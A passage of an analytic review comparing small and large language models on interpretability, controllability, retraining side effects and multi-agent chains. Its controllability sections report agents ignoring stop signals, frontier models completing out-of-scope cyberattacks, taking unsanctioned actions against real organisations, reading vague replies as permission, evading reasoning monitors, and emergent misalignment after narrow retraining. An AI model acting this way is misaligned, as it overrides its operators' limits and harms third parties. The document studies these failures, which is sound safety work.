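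On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the Chinchilla models with 1 and 7 billion parameters chose the right letter 25% and 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would (25%), while the 70-billion-parameter model chose it 68% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 32% when it was scored on the text of the answers instead of the letters, so it seems to have had some of the knowledge but no way to connect an answer with its letter. Researchers could not have learned how the largest model chooses the right letter by studying the smaller two.

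That gap may not come from size. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the skill appeared late because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, not because it is hard to learn. Later models have the skill at much smaller sizes, including those that Li and Subramani tested.

The team succeeded in finding the relevant parts of Chinchilla, which has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP blocks. 45 of these (32 heads and 13 blocks) accounted for 80% of the direct effect in favour of the right letter. When the team replaced the outputs of those 45 parts on one prompt with their outputs from a prompt that had a different right answer, the model switched to the second prompt's letter in most cases.

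Some heads bring information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads then use this information to find the matching letter, attend to it and raise its score. The attention patterns ruled out a different algorithm, in which the model copies each letter onto its answer text and reads it off from there. The team notes that one might have expected this algorithm from earlier work on induction heads. A first guess based on a mechanism known from small models would thus have been reasonable but wrong.

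Explaining what those heads compute was harder. The team could compress each head's queries and keys to three numbers without hurting its performance on ordinary questions, and guessed that the three numbers mean something like "the Nth item in a list". They then changed the prompts:

| Change to the prompt | How the explanation did |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between answers, or no introduction | Held up |
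| Random letters such as O, E, B and P | Recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
| The numbers 1 to 4 | Heads seemed not to contribute, and the model did the task badly |

So the heads partly track an item's place in a list and partly depend on the letters A to D. Someone relying on the simple description would have expected them to work equally well with any labels.

Small-model research offers no clean comparison for judging whether the model's size is to blame for this. According to Lieberum and colleagues, earlier studies had focused more on which parts of a model matter and how information flows between them than on what the information is. Drori's pronoun circuits, which came from far smaller models, failed in much the same way, breaking down on sentences unlike those he had used to find them.

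### Attribution graphs and the units of a circuit

Most attention heads and MLP blocks serve several purposes, so newer methods break the computation into finer features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. A transcoder learns to imitate an MLP block while using only a few features at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can also write to the outputs of later MLP blocks.

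An attribution graph shows which of these features were active on one prompt and how much each contributed to the others and to the answer. In 2025, Anthropic used such graphs to trace individual answers in one of its production models, which is much larger than the models in the Pythia study. But a graph covers only one prompt, whereas the circuit for identifying indirect objects covers a whole task. Outsiders also can't draw a graph without access to the model's weights.

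A graph also describes the substitute network, so it may misdescribe the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives one reason this could happen. Suppose a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Its first MLP block works out "Texas" from "Dallas", and its second works out "Austin" from "Texas". A faithful copy needs two active features, one for each step. But a cross-layer transcoder can produce the same outputs with one feature that responds to "Dallas" and writes "Texas" to the first block's output and "Austin" directly to the second's. Training penalises active features to keep the explanation short, so it can favour the one-feature version.

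The resulting graph would suggest that the model had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. It would predict the right answer on every prompt of this kind but mislead anyone who wanted to intervene. Changing "Texas" to "California" inside the real model should change the answer, but the graph gives no reason to expect that. The paper demonstrates the problem in a toy model whose true circuit is known. Preliminary evidence from real language models suggests that cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes imply sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

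Researchers can avoid a substitute network by tracing circuits in the model's own neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits made from MLP neurons are as sparse as those made from sparse autoencoder features. Researchers had moved away from neurons because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's subject-verb agreement. On questions about cities, states and capitals like those Anthropic had studied, small groups of neurons encoded single steps, such as finding the state from the city, and steering them changed the model's answer.

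This reduces the compute needed for tracing, because nobody has to train a second network first, and it removes one source of error. Individual neurons can still be hard to interpret. A hundred neurons that control agreement may also affect other behavior, and the ones that matter may change from one example to the next, as they did in Li and Subramani's circuits.

Methods for understanding models have improved but still fall short on the most capable systems. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list incompleteness, scalability and generalisability as open problems. They warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow.

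### Groups of skills in six large models

A larger model might still be easier to take apart if training sorts its abilities into separate groups of neurons. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested for this separation in six open models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, none of them designed to be modular. They used 46 tasks in four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

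Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different right answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The team scored every MLP neuron with the formula

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the altered prompt) × slope

where the slope is how strongly the model's preference for the right answer depends on that neuron. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "the keys" and 0.5 for "the key", and the slope is 0.4, its score is 0.6. A neuron that reacts just as strongly but has no influence on the choice of verb scores zero. For each task, the team kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

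The overlap between two tasks is the number of top neurons that both use, divided by the number that either uses. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone largely reproduced the four domains. Similar wording explains part of this, but grouping the tasks by the meaning of their prompts matched the domains much less well.

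Han and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect behaviour. They took the top neurons for one task and, while the model worked on another, gave them the values they would have had on the altered prompt. The columns on accuracy show the average loss in percentage points:

| Model | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, different domains | Accuracy lost, same domain | Accuracy lost, different domains |
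|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small, 24B | 11.1% | 3.2% | 23.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 12.4% | 2.6% | 24.0 | 2.1 |
| OLMo 2, 32B | 13.9% | 2.3% | 26.4 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 11.7% | 3.3% | 18.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 14.2% | 3.5% | 25.8 | 2.3 |
| Mistral Large, 123B | 12.5% | 2.9% | 23.1 | 2.7 |

The pattern is clear in every model. It is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in lost accuracy was not statistically significant.

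"Modular" is still a strong word for this structure, because two tasks in the same domain share only about 460 of their 2,000 top neurons (an overlap of 12.9%). The separation between domains is also much weaker beyond the most influential neurons. Overlap within a domain was 5.4 times as high as between domains for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times as high for the top 5%. In Qwen2.5-32B, interfering with the top 5% lowered scores by 43.0 points within the same domain and by 16.6 points in other domains.

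The losses also depend on how the neurons are changed. Inserting values from the altered prompt pushes the model towards a wrong answer. When the team set the neurons to their average values instead, Qwen2.5-32B lost only 8.0 points within formal reasoning and 1.8 within physical reasoning. The top neurons can therefore strongly influence the answer, but the model mostly works without them. An operator could use them to alter one kind of reasoning, but could not count on removing it by setting them to their average.

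### Whether separation grows with competence

Han and colleagues also ran the same analysis on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. They expressed the separation as an effect size: the difference between the average overlap within domains and between domains, divided by the spread of the overlaps. It was 0.37 in GPT-2 and at least 0.68 in each of the six large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's value fell to 0.17. The paper describes the effect in GPT-2 as an order of magnitude weaker, which overstates the difference, since 0.37 is more than half of 0.68.

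The team concludes that the organisation depends on how well a model can do the tasks. If so, small models would be a misleading guide to large ones, because their abilities would look less separate than a frontier system's. An attempt to adjust one kind of reasoning without disturbing the others could fail in a small model and work in a large one, contrary to the usual expectation that small models are easier to control.

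The comparison with GPT-2 can't establish this. GPT-2 is about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other six models, much older, and not tuned to follow instructions, so any of these differences could be responsible. Among the six, separation does not rise steadily with size. The cleanest comparison is within Qwen2.5, where the 72-billion-parameter version has a slightly lower ratio of same-domain to different-domain overlap than the 32-billion-parameter version. If separation does grow with size, it may have levelled off by 24 billion parameters.

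The choice of tasks is another problem. For the large models, the team kept a task only if the model got both versions right in at least 60% of pairs, and analysed only those pairs. Under that rule GPT-2 would have kept few tasks besides the language ones, so the team gave it all 46. It got both versions right in 77% of the language pairs but in only 3% to 9% of the others, mostly because it gave the same answer to both. Using all the tasks was a sensible way to check that the prompts alone don't produce the pattern. But when a model can't do arithmetic, the method has no arithmetic mechanism to find. GPT-2's weak result may mean that it lacks reasoning, and is little evidence about whether a small model that could reason would keep its skills separate.

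The same filter affects the comparison among the large models. Qwen2.5-72B passed it on all 46 tasks and OLMo 2 on only 35, yet OLMo 2 has the clearest separation in the table. This may be partly because the filter removed the tasks that were hardest for that model.

Li and Subramani's single-neuron circuits were also fairly specific in much smaller models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their method differs too much for a direct comparison, but their result makes it unlikely that neurons become specific only near 24 billion parameters. Armstrong and colleagues' failure to find subject neurons in small models doesn't contradict this, because they sorted texts by subject rather than tasks by the kind of reasoning required. Questions on different subjects, such as cells and treaties, may need the same operations, while doing a sum and answering a question about someone's feelings probably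 don't.

Researchers would learn more from testing models across a range of sizes than from another comparison with GPT-2. They would choose tasks from several domains that even the smallest model can do, use the same tasks and prompts at every size, and measure whether the overlap between domains falls as the models grow.

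## Instructions, limits and retraining: from small models to frontier agents

Most people who use a frontier system can't intervene on its internal workings, so they control it by telling it what to do and what to leave alone. Its developer can also retrain it on examples of the behaviour it should show. Larger models should follow instructions better, if only because they understand more of them, but that doesn't necessarily mean they stay within limits more reliably. Most of the evidence on limits comes from frontier agents, models that use tools to carry out long tasks.

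### Which outputs a prompt can reach

*GENCTRL* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applies control theory, the mathematics engineers use for systems such as autopilots, to conversations with a model. After some opening text, the user sends a message, the model replies, and software measures one property of the reply, such as its length or its formality on a scale from 0 to 1.

The reachable set for one opening contains every value that some sequence of messages can produce by a given turn. A model is controllable over a range of values if every value in that range is reachable from every opening. In practice, the team requires this for 90% of openings.

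To test control of formality, Cheng and colleagues sampled 61 openings unrelated to the task. They sent 204 requests for randomly chosen levels of formality from each opening, 12,444 conversations in total. They recorded which levels the model could reach from each opening, allowing an error of 0.1, and kept only the levels it could reach from all 61.

The number of requests comes from a simple bound. Suppose the scale has *N* bands, and a band counts as reachable if at least a share *p* of replies fall in it. The chance that *m* replies all miss one such band is at most (1 − *p*)^*m*, so the chance of missing any of them is at most *N* times that. Keeping this below *δ* requires

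*m* ≥ log(*δ*/*N*) / log(1 − *p*)

and never fewer than *N* replies. With 10 bands, *p* = 0.05 and *δ* = 0.05, 104 replies are enough for one opening. Being right about 61 openings at once takes more. The number of openings matters for a similar reason. Leaving rare replies aside, a band that fewer than 90% of openings can reach has a chance of less than 0.9^61, or about 0.2%, of turning up in all 61 sets.

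Calculating the bound doesn't require access to the model's internals, so a customer could use it on a hosted system. But Cheng and colleagues warn that it holds only for the chosen kinds of opening, message and measurement. A better-worded request might still produce a level of formality that these requests never did.

A model can reach a value without following requests for it. If it ignored the user and wrote at a random level of formality, it would eventually produce text in every band and so count as fully controllable. Two image generators behaved much like this. They could produce the whole range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report calibration, including the average gap between request and result. Calibration is closer to what an operator means by control.

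### Coverage by task and by size

Coverage is the share of the requested range that a model can reach from nearly all openings. The table shows coverage for three small models after five turns, with five worked examples in the opening request.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of formality | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| String of 1 to 10 characters | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
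| Average word length | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Even or odd number | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Success on one task poorly predicts success on another. Qwen3-4B has full coverage on two tasks but almost none on average word length, where it tended to produce stock sentences about a cat on a mat or a quick brown fox. Coverage is also a strict measure, because a value counts only if the model can reach it from every opening. For this reason, SmolLM3 had a coverage of zero even though it could usually give an even or odd number as asked.

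Correcting the models helped less than one might expect. In the formality test, every follow-up message stated the requested level, the level produced and the direction of the error, but the models often overshot the target instead of settling on it. Without worked examples, none of the three models had full coverage after five turns.

Cheng and colleagues then tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on three of these tasks. Coverage of formality and string length rose with size up to the largest model, and the biggest improvements in calibration came between 0.6 and 1.7 billion. For average word length, coverage and calibration jumped at 4 billion. Calibration on formality levelled off somewhere between 4 and 8 billion parameters, at a poor level. The 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, when random guessing would miss by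 0.33. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the formality series used one turn or five.)

Wu and colleagues steered the same five sizes of Qwen3 and detected no trend with size. Within this family, larger models are easier to control through text but not clearly easier to control with steering vectors. That makes sense if the difficulty lies in understanding the request, because a model doesn't have to understand a steering vector. But as in the steering study, size may not be the only cause.

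### Stop signals and forbidden actions

In these tasks, a model has no reason to disobey. An operator also needs it to stop, or to leave something undone, even when continuing would help it finish the job. *Position* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2026) defines a controllable system as one that yields when someone with authority halts, overrides, redirects or restricts it, and otherwise works normally.

Their benchmark, ControlBench, contains 900 agent tasks, 150 in each of six categories of security risk. Each task gives the agent a goal and an explicit restriction or stop signal, and specifies what counts as a violation. They ran the tasks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model. The table shows how often the agent failed to yield, with and without add-ons ("skills") meant to make it safer.

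| Tasks | No add-ons | Public safety add-ons | Automatically selected add-ons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Gathering information about internal systems | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Keeping unauthorised access | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

In many failures, the agent acknowledged the restriction and then kept pursuing the forbidden goal. Li and colleagues conclude that agents often treat a stop signal as a preference expressed in conversation rather than a binding order. They propose giving the authority to software outside the model, which would check every tool call and could end the run, but they haven't built it.

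The failure rate of 0.63 comes from tasks that the team wrote with adversarial prompting techniques and selected for a real conflict between goal and restriction, so it does not describe ordinary use. The benefit of the add-ons is also uncertain. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the add-ons alone, but their list of settings shows that the unprotected agent ran on a different host and had 900 seconds and up to eight retries per task, while the others had 600 seconds and five retries. An agent with less time has less opportunity to do anything forbidden, which could account for some of the 4- or 5-point difference. The failure rate also leaves out the half of the team's own definition that concerns doing the work, so an agent that did nothing would score zero, the best possible result.

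The experiments use only GPT-5.2, so they can't show whether larger models yield more readily. Li and colleagues cite findings that models often fail to put a developer's instructions above a user's conflicting ones, but they don't give rates by model size either. Results from running ControlBench on a series of models of different sizes would be hard to interpret, because the score counts an agent that makes real progress towards a forbidden act the same as one that completes it.

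### Attempts and completions

Suppose researchers tell two models to leave a certain server alone, and then give them a task that would be easier with access to it. The numbers are invented:

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Attempts that succeed | Runs with a completed violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Large | 10% | 90% | 9% |

The small model disregards the instruction twice as often as the large one. It completes fewer violations (last column) only because it is less skilled, which makes it look 4.5 times as safe by that measure. If it had the large model's skill and still disregarded the instruction as often as it does now, it would complete the forbidden action in 18% of runs.

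A test of controllability should report the attempt rate, because that shows whether the instruction affected what the model tried to do. The completion rate measures how much harm to expect, which anyone deciding whether to release a model needs to know. It also helps to measure ability separately, by permitting the same action and counting how often the models succeed.

Attempts depend partly on ability, since a model that doesn't find a forbidden route can't try it. Testers can reduce this problem by counting an early step that every model in the comparison can take, such as sending any command to the server. They also need to check that the models can do the permitted version of the task, because otherwise a model that gives up at once will look obedient.

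### The frontier record in 2026

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a comparison of OpenAI models on security tasks in a simulated environment, with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 took a smaller set of tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

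These are completion rates, and Astra's is 4.6 times Sol's, almost the same ratio as in the invented example. A difference in skill alone could produce this gap. For example, if Sol succeeded in 20% of its attempts and Astra in 95%, both would have made an attempt in about 31% of runs.

Some evidence suggests that the models also differed in disposition. AISI reports that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity, a broader measure than completed attacks, more often than the older models did. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack elsewhere. In some runs, Astra noted in its written reasoning that an action was out of scope before going ahead with it.

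Astra behaved better than the two older models in one respect, because it often asked for permission and they never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval. A test that records only whether an attack took place would miss whether the model had asked first. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results, because a model may act differently if it notices signs that its surroundings aren't real.

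In contrast, OpenAI's safety overview for Astra reports that, in the company's own tests, the model is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be right, since AISI examined one kind of situation and OpenAI summarised many. OpenAI also found that Astra could evade monitoring of its written reasoning, but mostly in tests that instructed it to do so. Those tests measure ability and give little evidence of what the model would do unprompted. In a clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

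Sometimes the instructions are part of the problem. AISI ran one security challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope, but OpenAI notes that it contained no explicit rules for how the agents could use their internet access. AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. The action counts are a poor basis for ranking the two models, because one run can contain several actions and the models may not have had equal numbers of runs.

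Frontier models are certainly becoming more capable. In December 2026, AISI reported on tests in which models tried to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A setup error had given the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes a British official warning that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

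AISI had assigned the attack, so these runs show no disregard for limits. They do suggest that a given rate of forbidden attempts becomes more dangerous with each generation. The two tests used different tasks, so the success rates can't be combined with the September figures to work out how often Astra attempted an out-of-scope attack.

At the end of September, OpenAI shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It could continue without asking permission and was less reliable at explaining what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off, and Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes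 her as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

In training, developers want an agent to keep going when it meets an obstacle, but some obstacles are deliberate limits. An agent that has learned to persist may not distinguish these limits from other obstacles. This would make attempts to get around limits more frequent, as well as more successful. But the press accounts give no rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody outside OpenAI can judge how large the regression was.

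The frontier results are good evidence that a more capable model does not necessarily respect limits better. But none of the comparisons varies size alone, so they are weak evidence about the effect of size.

### Whether narrow retraining stays narrow

OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the regression while it refines the underlying model. Further training is the usual way to correct behaviour, but its side effects can spread widely. In research on emergent misalignment, a model retrained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, then gives harmful answers to questions on unrelated subjects.

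In 2025, Turner and colleagues produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, so studying it takes little compute. Comparing rates between model sizes requires the same care as comparing violations, because a very small model may write answers so muddled that a judge can't tell whether they are harmful. Its rate would then partly reflect how well it writes.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives rates for three models that its researchers retrained, one each on medicine, finance and sports. They asked each model 168 questions outside its retraining subject and collected eight answers to each question.

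| Subject of retraining | Misaligned answers | Change in preference on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 26.8% | 0.290 |
| Finance | 34.5% | 0.296 |
| Sports | 27.3% | 0.290 |

The last column shows how far retraining raised the log probability of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one, measured on ten fixed pairs of answers. Each model's preference moved toward the misaligned answer on nine of the ten pairs. The other two models shifted as far as the medical model, even though the medical model had written the answers. With only ten pairs this is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that retraining on different subjects pushes a model in a similar direction.

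The finance model gave the most misaligned answers, but its preferences shifted barely more than the others'. A test on fixed answers can therefore miss differences that appear when a model writes freely. Multiple-choice tests of steering were similarly misleading about its effect on free text.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) uses several datasets and model families to examine why the damage spreads. It compares the models' activations before and after retraining. The change on prompts from the training subject overlapped moderately to strongly with the change on unrelated evaluation prompts, so retraining seems to act partly like a steering vector. Different learning schedules, tested on one narrow dataset, produced no strong example of a model that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

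These experiments show that retraining can change a model's answers to questions that seem unrelated to the new training examples. But they use harmful examples, and the clinic would retrain its summariser on correct ones, so a repair won't necessarily go wrong.

Retraining can also remove a limit that a developer built in. In October 2026, AISI assessed open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered their pretraining data. It found that the filtering was effective and selective but might not withstand fine-tuning. Shilov and colleagues' relearning tests had already raised this concern for language models. Open weights make a small model easier to inspect, but they also let anyone who downloads them try to remove its limits by fine-tuning.

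*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that narrow retraining causes much more misalignment on some questions than on others. The activations each question produced before the retraining partly predict its misalignment score afterward. This may be the paper's most useful finding for debugging, because a developer with access to the weights might use it to decide which questions unrelated to the retraining to check first.

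## Chains of small specialised models compared with one large model

Developers can split a job among several small models that pass text to one another. This gives a strong form of modularity without any special training method, because retraining one model can't alter the weights of another. But each model receives only what the others pass on, and a mistake in an early step can spoil every later one.

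### A summariser in five steps

Suppose the clinic replaces its single summariser with five small models, and has a sixth check their work:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Letter | The kind of letter, which determines the specialists |
| Diagnosis specialist | Letter | A list of conditions, each marked present or absent |
| Medication specialist | Letter | A list of drugs and doses |
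| Writer | Both lists | A summary for the doctor |
| Simplifier | Summary | A version for the patient |
| Checker | Input and output of each step | Accept, or send back for one more try |

Software stores everything that passes between the models. If a summary turns "no history of diabetes" into "history of diabetes", an engineer can look up the diagnosis model's list for that letter. If the list has "diabetes: absent", the error came from the writing model. She can then test the writing model alone on hundreds of lists with absent conditions, retrain or replace it, and run the stored lists through the new version. She doesn't need to see any weights or activations, so she could do most of this with models that run on another company's servers.

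Some of these benefits don't require small models. The clinic could send all five requests to one large model and keep the same logs. But retraining that model to write better could also make its diagnoses less accurate.

### The case for small models in agents

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the requests an agent sends to a language model are narrow and repetitive, so a small model trained for the job is good enough. Belcak and colleagues count a model as small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 meant most models under 10 billion parameters. According to the figures they cite, running a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion. Fine-tuning the smaller model takes a few hours on a graphics card, so a developer can fix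 a behaviour overnight.

They also describe how to convert an existing agent to use small models. The developer records the agent's requests to the large model, removes private data, groups similar requests, and fine-tunes a small model for each group on roughly 10,000 to 100,000 examples. The logs that help an engineer find faults also serve as training data, but they can pass on the large model's mistakes unless the developer filters those out.

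For three open-source agents, Belcak and colleagues estimate that small models could handle 40%, 60% and 70% of the requests. These are judgements about how the agents use their models, and the team didn't replace any of them to check. If all requests cost the same and a small model is 20 times cheaper, moving 60% of them would cut the bill to

0.40 + 0.60 / 20 = 0.43

of the original. The requests that stay with the large model would then make up 93% of what remains, so further savings would depend on the hardest requests.

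One objection to small specialised models is that a large model understands language better than a small one of the same generation, even on narrow tasks. Belcak and colleagues reply that fine-tuning can close the gap, and that a well-designed agent breaks problems into steps too simple for general understanding to matter much. Another objection is that a provider can keep one large shared model in use more easily than a company can keep a dozen specialised ones in use. They concede that this depends on the case. They also say modular systems are faster to debug, but give no measurements.

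The researchers work at Nvidia, and their evidence includes several of the company's own models and programs. Nvidia gains if more people use agents, but it isn't obvious that it gains more from small models than from large ones, because it sells hardware for both data centres and personal computers.

### How errors add up

If each of five steps is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chain is right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). A large model that does the whole job at once only has to be right more than 77% of the time to beat the chain.

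A checker can help a lot. Suppose it catches 80% of errors, never rejects correct work, and allows one retry, which is again right 95% of the time. The reliability of each step is then

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.988

and five steps give 0.988⁵, or about 94%.

This calculation relies heavily on independence. A model that tries again on the same input may well repeat its mistake. If the checker comes from the same base model as the writer, it may share the misunderstanding that caused the error. The table shows what happens under other assumptions:

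| Assumption | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 95.0% | 77% |
| Checker catches 80% of errors, retries succeed 95% of the time | 98.8% | 94% |
| Checker catches 80%, retries succeed half the time | 97.0% | 86% |
| Checker catches 40%, retries succeed half the time | 96.0% | 82% |
| All the models, including the checker, fail on the same 5% of letters | 95.0% | 95% |

In the last row, more letters get through without any error because the errors fall on the same letters. But the checker fails on exactly those letters, so nobody gets a warning, and adding another checker of the same kind wouldn't help. A shared base model could therefore make a chain more reliable on average while making its remaining faults harder to catch.

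Voting also depends on the models making independent errors. To support their expert orchestration, Quirke and colleagues cite Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that a majority of independent judges, each better than chance, is more reliable than one judge. Three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time give a correct majority 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 80%. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes to make agent systems reliable through redundancy and consensus, but shared mistakes would limit the gains there too.

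Developers can run two models on the same letters and measure how often both fail on the same one. If each model fails on 5% of the letters, both would fail on about 0.25% if their errors were independent. A much higher rate would mean that the models share weaknesses.

### When dividing a task helps

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, design and task. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and gave every design the same prompts and tools. In the simplest team, agents work alone and software joins their answers. In a centralised team, a coordinator divides the task and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its agents can also message one another.

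The centralised team is the closest to the clinic's chain. The table shows its average success rate over the models tested:

| Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
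| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis divides naturally because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the coordinator then combines their findings. In the Minecraft task, each action depends on the one before. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks into place and crafting the wall. The multi-agent team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, although only the crafting job was needed. Their messages used computation that could have gone into the task.

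Averaged over all tasks and team designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results varied so much that the average is of little use for choosing a design for a particular job.

Kim and colleagues estimate that teams of independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for centralised teams. These figures, based on records of the agents' work, describe how much extra computation coordination failures cause, not how much more often the teams fail. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, centralised teams on 53.7%, and independent teams on 63.0%, about 1.2 times the single-agent rate. The researchers found that error amplification had no significant effect on success after they accounted for other differences between the designs.

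In their results, factual errors fell by an average of 22.7% in designs where agents check each other's work, whereas the imaginary checker above removed 76% of errors at each step. If a checker removed only 22.7% at each step, a step that was right 95% of the time would improve to about 96.1%, and all five steps would be right 82% of the time instead of 94%. This comparison is rough because the measured reduction applies to whole tasks, not single steps, but an operator shouldn't count on 94% without testing the checker.

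### What a team costs

A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. The paper describes the token budgets as matched but elsewhere reports 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens for the teams, so the number of turns is the more reliable measure. If each turn cost the same, the centralised team would cost nearly four times as much as the single agent, for about the same average success.

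Small models could reverse that comparison. If a turn by a small model costs a twentieth as much, a centralised team of small models would cost about 19% (3.85 / 20) as much as a single large agent. This assumes that the small models need no more turns than the models in the study and succeed as often, which Kim and colleagues didn't test. Their agents were general models with different prompts, not fine-tuned specialists, so the study shows the effect of dividing the work but provides little evidence about specialisation. Belcak and colleagues don't compare a chain of small specialists with a frontier model either.

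The closest evidence comes from teams that mixed stronger and weaker models on the web task. In centralised teams from all three companies, strong models working under a weak coordinator did better than weak models working under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, a weak coordinator with strong workers scored 0.42, compared with 0.32 for a team of only strong models. Belcak and colleagues suggest the opposite arrangement for some agents, with a large model directing small ones. Fine-tuning might make up for the weaker workers, but these results are no evidence that it would. In a wider set of 13 mixed teams on the same task, centralised teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points below teams of strong models, while decentralised teams averaged 2 points above them.

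*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by another group that single agents often match or beat teams with the same tools and retrieved information, at much lower cost.

### Whether better models still need a team

Kim and colleagues found that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. Above that level, the overhead of coordination outweighs the smaller gains still available. If the threshold holds, any gain in accuracy from dividing a particular job will disappear as models improve. Teams would keep an advantage only on some of the tasks that single agents still mostly fail. On command-line tasks, for example, centralised teams did worse than single agents, which succeeded 34.4% of the time.

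They call this their most robust finding, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than that description suggests. One term in their formula represents how the benefit of adding agents changes with the single agent's success rate. This term is significant in the basic analysis (p = 0.004), but not after a correction for the number of terms tested, and it becomes only a "directional pattern" when the analysis allows for results from the same benchmark being related. The term that remains significant in both checks is the single agent's success rate by itself, which may mean little more than that easy tasks are also easy for teams. Better support comes from software and command-line tasks, where the 45% rule gave the right answer for 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

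The formula is more useful for choosing a design than for predicting a score. It explains about 37% of the variation in results held back from the fit, but identifies the best design in 87% of cases. Its predictions for held-out newer models on the web task were off by an average of about 8 percentage points, which is encouraging but covers only one benchmark. The strongest models in the main study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models have since overtaken all three.

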